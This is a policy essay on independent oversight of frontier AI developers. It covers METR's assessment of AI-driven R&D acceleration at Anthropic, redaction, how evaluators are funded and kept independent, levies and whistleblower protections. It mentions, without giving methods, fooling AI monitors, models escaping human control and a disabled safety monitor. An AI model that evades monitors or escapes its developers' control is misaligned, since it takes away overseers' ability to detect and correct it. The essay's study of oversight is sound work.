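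METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the fullest test so far of what an embedded evaluator can tell the public. METR set out to measure whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. If each generation of models helps build the next one faster, there is less time to notice and fix problems.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team put in the hours of roughly 2.5 full-time workers at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

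METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score so that researchers can compare models of different ages. The results depend a good deal on how one does the sums:

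| Analysis | Recent rate of improvement, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later improvement look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

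METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI's extra contribution.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions, disclose that evidence had been redacted, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

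Readers can still check some of the work by running public benchmarks on Anthropic's released Claude models to see whether scores have risen faster since October 2025. They can also judge whether a range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to support "about twice". But they cannot properly check the 80% figure, because it is the judgement of people who saw evidence that others cannot see. The same is true of METR's finding, which Lorica highlights, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important conclusion for anyone deciding how quickly to regulate, and Anthropic withheld the details of the bottlenecks.

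Anthropic also dropped part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should see records of this division. The episode shows that Anthropic controlled the scope of the assessment, though it does not show that the company had anything embarrassing to hide.

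METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, a possible conflict of interest. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising redactions. It criticised the redactions anyway, though an evaluator with fewer other partners might have softened its criticism.

### The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report

On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It reviews a report that Anthropic had released in August, which METR had also read in its private version. Anthropic's report addressed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This is slightly different from the question in METR's own assessment, which was how quickly the models were improving from all causes.

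*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

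The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate of just below 2, but it was still misleading. A reader told that the factor was "not yet" 2 might have guessed 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that Anthropic thought the factor might already have passed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic publicly admitted some uncertainty. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that the company had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further progress. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which a developer is supposed to become more careful.

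No outsider working from public documents could have found this discrepancy. An evaluator who had seen the private version but could publish only a general verdict might have reported only that it agreed the risk was low. The comparison was useful because METR could read both texts and publicly describe the difference. To its credit, Anthropic did not redact the private wording, though it could have.

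### When redaction is justified

Security is the best reason for redaction. Publishing the exact way to fool a company's monitors would help anyone who wanted to fool them, including a future model trained on the report. A company that shares its most valuable files with outside evaluators also has reason to worry about the evaluators' own security, because attackers could steal the files from them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that they got nothing sensitive in either case, but treated both as near misses.

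In November, however, Anthropic gave a different reason, saying it had removed confidential material that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, since a faster race leaves everyone less time for precautions, but a company protecting its trade secrets would say the same. Both motives may be sincere, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the redacted material each one explains.

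The argument for confidentiality is strong when it applies to methods, since a description of a new training method could save a competitor months. It is weaker for measurements. A competitor who learns that a certain kind of research has sped up by 60%, for example, knows that progress is possible but not how to achieve it. Some measurements reveal more, because a result can show which approach is worth copying. That is a reason to decide case by case what to publish, preferably with someone other than the developer making the decision.

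Brundage and colleagues argue that the public can rely on auditors who keep the evidence confidential, as investors rely on financial auditors. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early for this in AI. Accountants have settled rules for what counts as revenue, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a developer's training may only have taught the model to do well on the available tests. Experts who have to argue about what the evidence means need to see it.

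Each argument suits a different kind of claim. If a developer promised to run a test before releasing a model, a trustworthy auditor can confirm that it did, and few people need to read the files. A claim that the risk is low depends on choices of method and on judgements that other experts might reject. The science is not mature enough to justify trusting a verdict on that kind of claim without seeing the evidence.

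Even complete access may produce little evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. An evaluator could spend a year with a company's engineers and leave with only impressions if nobody had devised a test that would give different results for a safe model and a dangerous one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar point from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who said of METR's access to Anthropic that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

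A sensible compromise would give a regulator the full report. Brundage and colleagues recommend unredacted versions for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. An official with the full text could overrule a redaction that protected only the company's reputation, and could order the publication of older evidence once it no longer helped competitors. A captured regulator would probably approve whatever redactions the developer wanted, so advocates of tripartism would want a third-party guardian to see the full text as well. The evaluator could be that guardian only if the developer could not withdraw the evaluator's access.

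### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers will never get inside access at Anthropic or OpenAI. They test the products that anyone can use, and often find faults by doing what the company's terms of service forbid, such as trying to get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards. The company can close their accounts, and might sue them for breach of contract or under laws against hacking. The threat of a suit may deter a graduate student from this work even if the suit would fail.

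A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise people who follow certain rules. For AI research, it has to cover both lawsuits and account suspensions, since a researcher who cannot be sued but has lost access to the model still cannot finish the study. In 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI safety research from copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks. It thought the companies' control over their platforms hindered researchers more than that law did.

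Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers and developers help create targeted safe harbours to protect auditors and independent researchers who act in good faith. Auditors would have to follow established best practices to qualify, and victims of real harm should still have someone to sue.

The safe harbour needs conditions because a researcher and a criminal may type the same things. Someone who gets a model to write malicious software could claim, once caught, to have been studying its safeguards. Under a workable rule, researchers would register beforehand, stay away from other people's systems and data, and tell the company about a dangerous flaw some weeks before publishing it. But if the company could refuse to register anyone it disliked, the safe harbour would protect only researchers the company accepted, as invitation-only access does.

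Uninvited researchers cannot see training records or interview staff, so they could not have found the difference between the two versions of Anthropic's report. But they have no privileged access to lose by criticizing a developer. They are also the closest thing in AI evaluation to the rivals that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted every guardian to have. If METR reported that a model's safeguards were sound and a student broke them in an afternoon, METR would have to explain its finding. Uninvited researchers can make such challenges only about the parts of a developer's work that the public can access.

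## Paying for oversight without losing independence

The developer is the obvious candidate to pay the evaluators who work inside it, because it can easily afford to. But it also has the most to gain from a favorable report.

### What independence means

"Independence" can mean several things. An overseer is financially independent if it could survive losing any one source of money. It is organisationally independent if the company it checks does not choose its staff, edit its reports or decide when its work ends. It is socially independent if its staff are not friends, partners or recent colleagues of the people they judge. It is intellectually independent if its ideas about what is dangerous, and how to measure it, did not come from the company or people close to it.

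An overseer can be independent in some ways and not in others. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, but Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so losing the fee would barely affect it. METR takes no cash from developers, but its staff have friends who work for them. A government institute needs nothing from any developer, but a minister can close it.

Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Shares and contracts leave records, so an outsider can check these conditions. Friendships and shared beliefs are harder to document, and a rule against them would exclude many people who know how to test a frontier model.

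### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied an audit system that the state's High Court introduced in 1996. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an auditor, who measured its emissions in three seasons each year and reported to the regulator.

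Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

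The researchers and the regulator changed the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
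4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a dangerous air pollutant, but the re-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Auditors had reported most readings as just under the limit, which let plants pass without looking suspiciously clean.

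| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm reported more honestly when the pool paid it, so better auditors volunteering for the new system cannot explain the change.

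About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. They had good reason to, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the study.

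Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

The re-checks would be the hardest part to copy in AI because competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model would sabotage its developer, while engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with a re-checker, they would learn to predict the re-checker's opinion. Re-checks would work better on narrower questions, such as whether a developer ran a test or whether its logs match its report.

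Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of candidates. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas frontier AI has perhaps a dozen serious evaluators, each with its own specialism. The experiment also dealt with auditors who lied to keep their clients. A fixed fee from a pool removes that motive, but it does not correct an evaluator who trusts the developer's staff too much because she learned the subject with them.

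### How AI evaluators are paid now

Most of METR's funding comes from donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK AI Security Institute has also given it money, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR's *Updates* for August 2026 lists around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. That is a large sum for an organisation of about 35 people, though it represents pledges rather than a year's spending.

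METR now accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Barnes, earlier described it in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* as open to donations from developers' employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such donations stayed below half of its funding. Barnes had worked at OpenAI and later sold all her shares in the company to reduce any conflict of interest.

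METR took no payment for its November assessment of Anthropic but did receive free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge for them. METR used the free tokens mostly to analyse data.

Accenture's evaluators work under a more ordinary arrangement, in which the client, Anthropic, pays. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models, and the two companies set up a joint business group to do so in late 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer, and Accenture appears not to meet that condition. The size of the evaluation fee matters less here than the partnership, which a harsh report could damage.

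An assessor's ties to a developer's competitor can also create a conflict of interest. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has Anthropic as an investor. Anthropic's stake was small, but if Goodfire criticised OpenAI, readers would want to know about the investment.

### The dispute over METR and Anthropic

In September, Amodei promised to let in outside evaluators, named METR as an example, and compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Within days, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, too small, and present only as long as Anthropic allows it.

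The charge of social closeness is based on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw. That is probably right for at least some staff, though METR could keep them off particular assessments. METR discloses conflicts that it cannot remove, as it did with the team member who had turned down a job at Anthropic.

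METR names 25 technical staff, although not all of them assess companies, so Gyges overstates the staffing problem by doubting that METR has enough relevant people for a poker game. Gyges is still right to worry, because six people cannot follow everything that thousands of employees do. But a team that small can answer a well-chosen question, as consumer advocates do with offices of 10 to 15 people.

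METR confirms that it receives "significant" free tokens from developers and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Tokens used to test the donor's own model are a form of access, since METR could hardly test the model without running it, but tokens used for other work are a subsidy. If a donor such as Anthropic withdrew that subsidy, METR would have to find the money elsewhere or do less. METR could resolve this concern cheaply by publishing the value of the tokens and paying for those it does not use in evaluations.

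#### Donors with shares in Anthropic

Donor funding is more complicated because some donors have ties to developers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of work on AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

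Coefficient funded the research centre from which METR split off in 2023. Gyges adds that METR recently received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but concedes being unable to prove it. If the grant is part of the $71 million, it is about 14% of the total. METR could survive without that money, though its budget would be tighter.

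Bass (2026) made the much stronger claim, in a post on X, that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and could not afford to see the company fail. He based this on the Anthropic stock held by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which he valued at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. The payroll claim is false, since METR takes no money from Anthropic. METR also does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient among its supporters, although its list is incomplete.

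That list includes other funders with links to Anthropic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, took part in the same round. Either may have sold shares since, but the critics are right that some of METR's money comes from people who have invested in the company it assesses.

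Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the charge to the 12 organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. He traces people who have moved between developers, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for instance, advised OpenAI on policy and worked for the charity Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the forum. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

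Ties between evaluators matter most when one developer relies on several of those evaluators, as OpenAI does with METR and Transluce, because they may all overlook the same problem.

#### Replies to the charge

Some donors have moved their shares into charities and can no longer profit from them personally. Bak-Coleman expects this reply and thinks it overlooks the structure of the funding. He has a point, because a foundation's budget still grows with Anthropic's value even if its founder gains nothing. But a foundation's only leverage over METR's findings is to give less next time, and METR has other donors.

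METR's behaviour is a better defence of its independence. In its review of Anthropic's August report, METR publicly argued that the company's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. In its November assessment, it complained about the redactions. METR probably would have done neither if its main concern were pleasing Anthropic.

Bass counters by arguing that alarming findings also help Anthropic, because they make its models sound powerful and bring donations to the groups that warn about them. A report that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before could indeed please investors while frightening legislators. But if reassuring and alarming reports both count as proof of bias, no METR report could count against the theory. A useful test is whether METR publishes findings that would hurt Anthropic however people read them, such as evidence that the company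 broke a promise or let its safeguards lapse.

Gyges also accuses METR of failing to correct Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, and is right that the comparison was misleading. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement, denies that METR had audited GPT-4 or Claude, or had meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. But that statement concerned informal pilots, and METR now has desks at Anthropic and publishes assessments of the company.

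METR's conflict-of-interest policy contains a sensible test, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff write down every potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The answer is probably no for results that others can reproduce, but probably yes for METR's guess about how much of Anthropic's speed-up is due to AI, which readers have to take on trust.

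This is why METR should not be the only evaluator inside Anthropic, and why at least one of the others should come from outside the circle that Bak-Coleman describes. It does not show that METR has slanted any of its findings.

### Levies that fund oversight elsewhere

Other industries often pay for their overseers through a levy, a compulsory charge that firms cannot withdraw when they dislike a finding. Three American examples divide control over the money differently:

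| Overseer | Who pays | Who controls the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors | Mostly listed companies, according to their market value | The board proposes it and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves it |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Mostly reactor owners and other licence holders | Congress |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks | Banks, according to their assets | The office itself |

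The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission comes closest to the kind of oversight people now want for AI. Its resident inspectors work full time at each power plant. The plant's owner pays for much of their work through the commission's fees but cannot remove them.

A levy does not keep a regulator independent if firms can choose which regulator receives it. The Office of Thrift Supervision, another American bank regulator, got its income from fees paid by lenders that could switch regulators by changing their charter. One lender, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of that income. The office supervised it leniently until 2008, when Washington Mutual collapsed in the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the office two years later.

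The fee formula also affects who pays for oversight. Under its Digital Services Act, the EU charges the largest online platforms a supervision fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide profit. Meta complained that unprofitable platforms paid nothing, leaving others to cover the cost. A similar rule for AI would exempt any developer that spent all its revenue on computing power.

An overseer's leaders can be dismissed even when its funding is secure. In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission removed the chairman of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, while the levy that funds the board continued as usual. An overseer therefore also needs fixed terms for its leaders and limits on who can dismiss them.

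### Paying public interest groups in California

Levies usually pay officials, while intervenor compensation pays public interest groups for taking part in regulatory proceedings. California's Public Utilities Commission has one of the most developed schemes. When an electricity company there asks to raise its prices, a consumer group can question the company's witnesses, present its own evidence and later claim back its costs.

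The group must represent customers and show that taking part would cause it significant financial hardship. An organisation can show hardship if each member has little money at stake compared with the cost of the case. The group usually files an early notice with its plans and an estimate of its costs. It then submits a claim within 60 days of the commission's final decision.

To be paid, the group must have made a "substantial contribution", meaning that its work substantially helped the commission because the decision adopted all or part of the group's factual claims, legal arguments or recommendations. The group does not have to win the case. The commission pays market rates for people with similar training and experience, up to what it or the utility would pay for comparable work.

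Suppose a group spends 400 hours on a case at $300 an hour and hires an expert for $30,000, for a total claim of $150,000. If the commission adopted one of the group's three proposals, it could award the full amount, or it could deduct hours that duplicated someone else's work or did not help. The utility normally pays the award and recovers it through its prices, which would cost each of a million customers 15 cents.

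Utilities object to paying for work that may duplicate what the state's own consumer advocate does. The groups doing the work complain that payment arrives late and may never come. They must finance the whole case first, which favours established organisations. The commission is supposed to rule on a claim within 75 days, but California's state auditor criticised it in 2013 for often taking longer.

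The commission also decides whether its critics were useful, so a group has an incentive to make proposals that the commission is ready to accept. A captured regulator could adopt none of a group's arguments and pay it nothing. For frontier AI, a safer scheme would have a separate panel judge claims, pay part of the cost in advance and reward evidence that proved correct even if the regulator ignored it. Any such scheme would also need proceedings for groups to join, but neither California's frontier AI law nor the EU's AI Act gives them a role in decisions about a particular developer.

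### What a levy on frontier AI could look like

As an illustration, suppose a law charges each frontier developer 0.1% of its AI revenue, with a minimum of $5 million so that a company with few sales but a powerful model still contributes.

| Developer | AI revenue | Levy |
|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $60 million |
| B | $50 billion | $50 million |
| C | $25 billion | $25 million |
| D | $10 billion | $10 million |
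| E | $1 billion | $5 million (the minimum) |
| **Total** | **$146 billion** | **$150 million** |

Different bodies would decide how to spend each part, so that a company would have to win over more than one of them:

| Purpose | Amount | Who allocates it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | $90 million | The regulator approves qualified evaluators, and a lottery assigns two to each developer |
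| Re-checks of their work | $20 million | A public body that does not appoint the evaluators |
| Public interest groups | $25 million | An independent grants panel with fixed terms |
| Reserve | $15 million | Nobody, unless a developer withholds payment or an emergency arises |

The first line provides $18 million of evaluation for each developer. At $500,000 a year for each evaluator, including computing power and security, that would pay for 36 people, six times the size of METR's team at Anthropic. A developer could object to an evaluator with a specific conflict, such as a stake in a competitor, but could not pick the replacement.

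Developer A pays 40% of the total, about three times the share that Washington Mutual paid its regulator. The danger to independence is smaller if A cannot move to another regulator and its payment does not go to its own evaluators. The law should charge every developer that sells in the country, wherever it trains its models, so that A cannot avoid the charge by relocating only on paper. A could still lobby the legislature to cut the rate, so the law should fix it for several years at a time.

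The levy would do little at first to make evaluators more socially and intellectually independent, because the lottery would draw on much the same people who do the work today. Some of the money should therefore go to training people from other fields, such as nuclear inspectors and bank examiners, to assess AI developers. They would start with fewer friends at the companies, though they would need a year or two to learn the subject.

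## Whistleblowers inside AI companies

Even an evaluator who is well paid from a levy can ask for a record only if she suspects it exists. Employees know which records exist, which tests nobody ran and which warnings managers ignored.

### What counts as whistleblowing

Most researchers use a definition that Janet Near and Marcia Miceli proposed in 1985. Whistleblowing is when current or former members of an organisation disclose its illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act. Take again the engineer whose team switched off a safety monitor for two weeks. She could respond in several ways:

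| What she does | What it is | Who decides what outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her manager it was a mistake | Internal dissent | The company |
| Tells the attorney general that the company falsely claimed the monitor had been running | Whistleblowing | The engineer |
| Secretly sends the logs to a journalist | Leaking | The engineer and the journalist |
| Answers an embedded evaluator's questions, as her job requires | Authorised contact | The company, through its contract and instructions |

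These categories overlap. A leak that exposes wrongdoing is also whistleblowing, and the law sometimes treats a complaint to a manager as whistleblowing too. Contact stops being authorised if the engineer tells the evaluator more than the company allowed, and she and the company may disagree about what was allowed. Whistleblower laws mostly protect disclosures to particular recipients, so her motives matter less than whom she tells.

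### Why a guardian needs insiders

If the company has hidden the two-week gap from the regulator, a guardian who relies on the regulator's information won't know about it either. An insider can tell them both which logs to ask for.

A guardian could also help employees who report problems to a captured regulator. They cannot make the regulator act, but a guardian who could read their reports could prosecute. California's rules on frontier AI do not allow for this. Employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not list public interest groups. Before sharing a report, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. From 2027 the attorney general must publish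 anonymous, aggregated information about the reports, which may at least show whether anyone is using the system.

### What California protects

California already protected employees who reported illegal conduct to the government or to someone in the company who could correct it. SB 53 made more conduct illegal, such as breaking a promise in a safety framework or hiding a serious incident from the state. The existing protections now cover any employee who reports such conduct. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as the law's major success.

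Some employees can also report a danger that breaks no law. The definitions, as reproduced by FindLaw, limit this group to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this wording could cover anyone with a role in information security or only a few members of the safety team, and a court may have to decide. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties can't be sure of protection.

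SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors. Early drafts included them, along with board members and corporate officers, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. "Illusion" is too strong, since every employee can report a violation, but the omission is serious because developers often hire contractors to attack a model in search of weaknesses. Outside evaluators have no protection either, so SB 53 would not stop a developer from punishing one who went to the attorney general. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

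Large developers must also provide a channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. FindLaw's copy of the main section sets out how it works:

1. The employee reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53, and needs only to believe in good faith that the information shows one.
2. The company tells the employee every month how its investigation is going and what it has done.
3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

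To win a retaliation case, an employee needs "reasonable cause" for their belief, which is a higher standard than good faith. Someone acting in good faith could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no legal protection.

An employee who sues must show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can temporarily block the punishment, and must consider whether it would frighten other employees into silence. The company may have to pay a successful employee's legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the employee's lawsuit is a much greater risk to a large developer.

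### What Europe protects

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers many more people, including contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, shareholders and board members. It also protects whistleblowers' colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not cover family members, although in many San Francisco Bay Area couples both partners work in AI.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act from August 2026. The AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025 that lets people with a professional connection to a model provider report suspected breaches anonymously and in any official EU language. For about the first eight months, its users were protected only if their report also fell under another law the directive covered, such as one on product safety or personal data.

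The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. Employees can usually go public if they have already reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time. They can do so immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.

The directive takes effect through the employment laws of EU countries, but most people who build frontier models work in the United States. A researcher in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but if her employer finds out and fires her, she will probably have to rely on California law. SB 53 protects reports about dangers made to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but it does not mention foreign regulators.

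### Dangers that break no law

Suppose an employee believes that a new model would let ordinary criminals shut down hundreds of hospitals. The company has run every test it promised, described the results truthfully and decided to accept the risk. It has broken no rule in SB 53, so the employee has no violation to report.

The danger would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 either. The law requires a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also help make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. If a criminal directs the attack on the hospitals, the danger falls outside the definition regardless of the number of deaths.

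Even when a danger fits the definition, an employee may find it hard to report with confidence, because they would need to estimate the harm from something that has never happened. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would be too small to qualify, while New York's general whistleblower law covers a significant danger to even one person. And if no law has been broken, California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene, so an employee could make a fully protected report that nobody has the power to act on.

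The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would close much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It covers current and former employees and contractors, who could report a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, as well as security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced model. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a member of Congress or a manager with authority over the problem.

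Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful claimant would get their job back, double back pay, and compensation. No contract could take these rights away or force the dispute into private arbitration. Congress has passed similar laws for particular industries, including nuclear energy in 1978, according to CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

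The bill had not left its first committee by May 2026, according to BillTrack50. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) thought the defence bill gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. No version appears to have become law by early December.

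Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of listed companies who report securities fraud. That protection could extend to employees who report a lawful danger, because hiding it from shareholders can still be illegal.

### Who exposes wrongdoing, and whether rewards help

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), the best-known study of who exposes corporate wrongdoing, traced who brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which is responsible for policing such fraud, 7%.

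Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that, as a result of blowing the whistle, they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, against 14% in other industries. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so an employee who exposes fraud there can often bring a qui tam suit and keep part of the recovery. Healthcare also differs from other industries in many other ways, and the study could count only frauds that somebody discovered. It found no sign that the prospect of a reward had produced more frivolous suits.

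Later studies come closer to isolating the effect of rewards. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses court rulings that made qui tam suits more or less lucrative in different parts of the United States. Where the incentives grew, employees brought more suits and the government joined a larger share of them, which suggests that the additional cases were not weak.

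Since 2011 the SEC has also paid whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies that similar state laws already covered. They estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12–22%. It also attracts many low-value tips. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips the SEC received in its 2024 financial year.

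Internal channels can be useful too. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied nearly two million reports to the internal hotlines of American companies. Companies whose employees used these hotlines more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements. This may be because well-run companies attract more reports, but the result still gives directors reason to doubt that an absence of reports is good news.

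AI developers pay so well that a reward would need to be large. Sayidali and colleagues recall that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. A reward of 30% would replace that sum only if the penalty were almost $7 million, but SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which would yield $300,000. European fines are large enough to fund such a reward. A developer with a turnover of $10 billion could owe 3% of it, or $300 million, and a tenth of that would be $30 million. But the EU directive does not provide for rewards.

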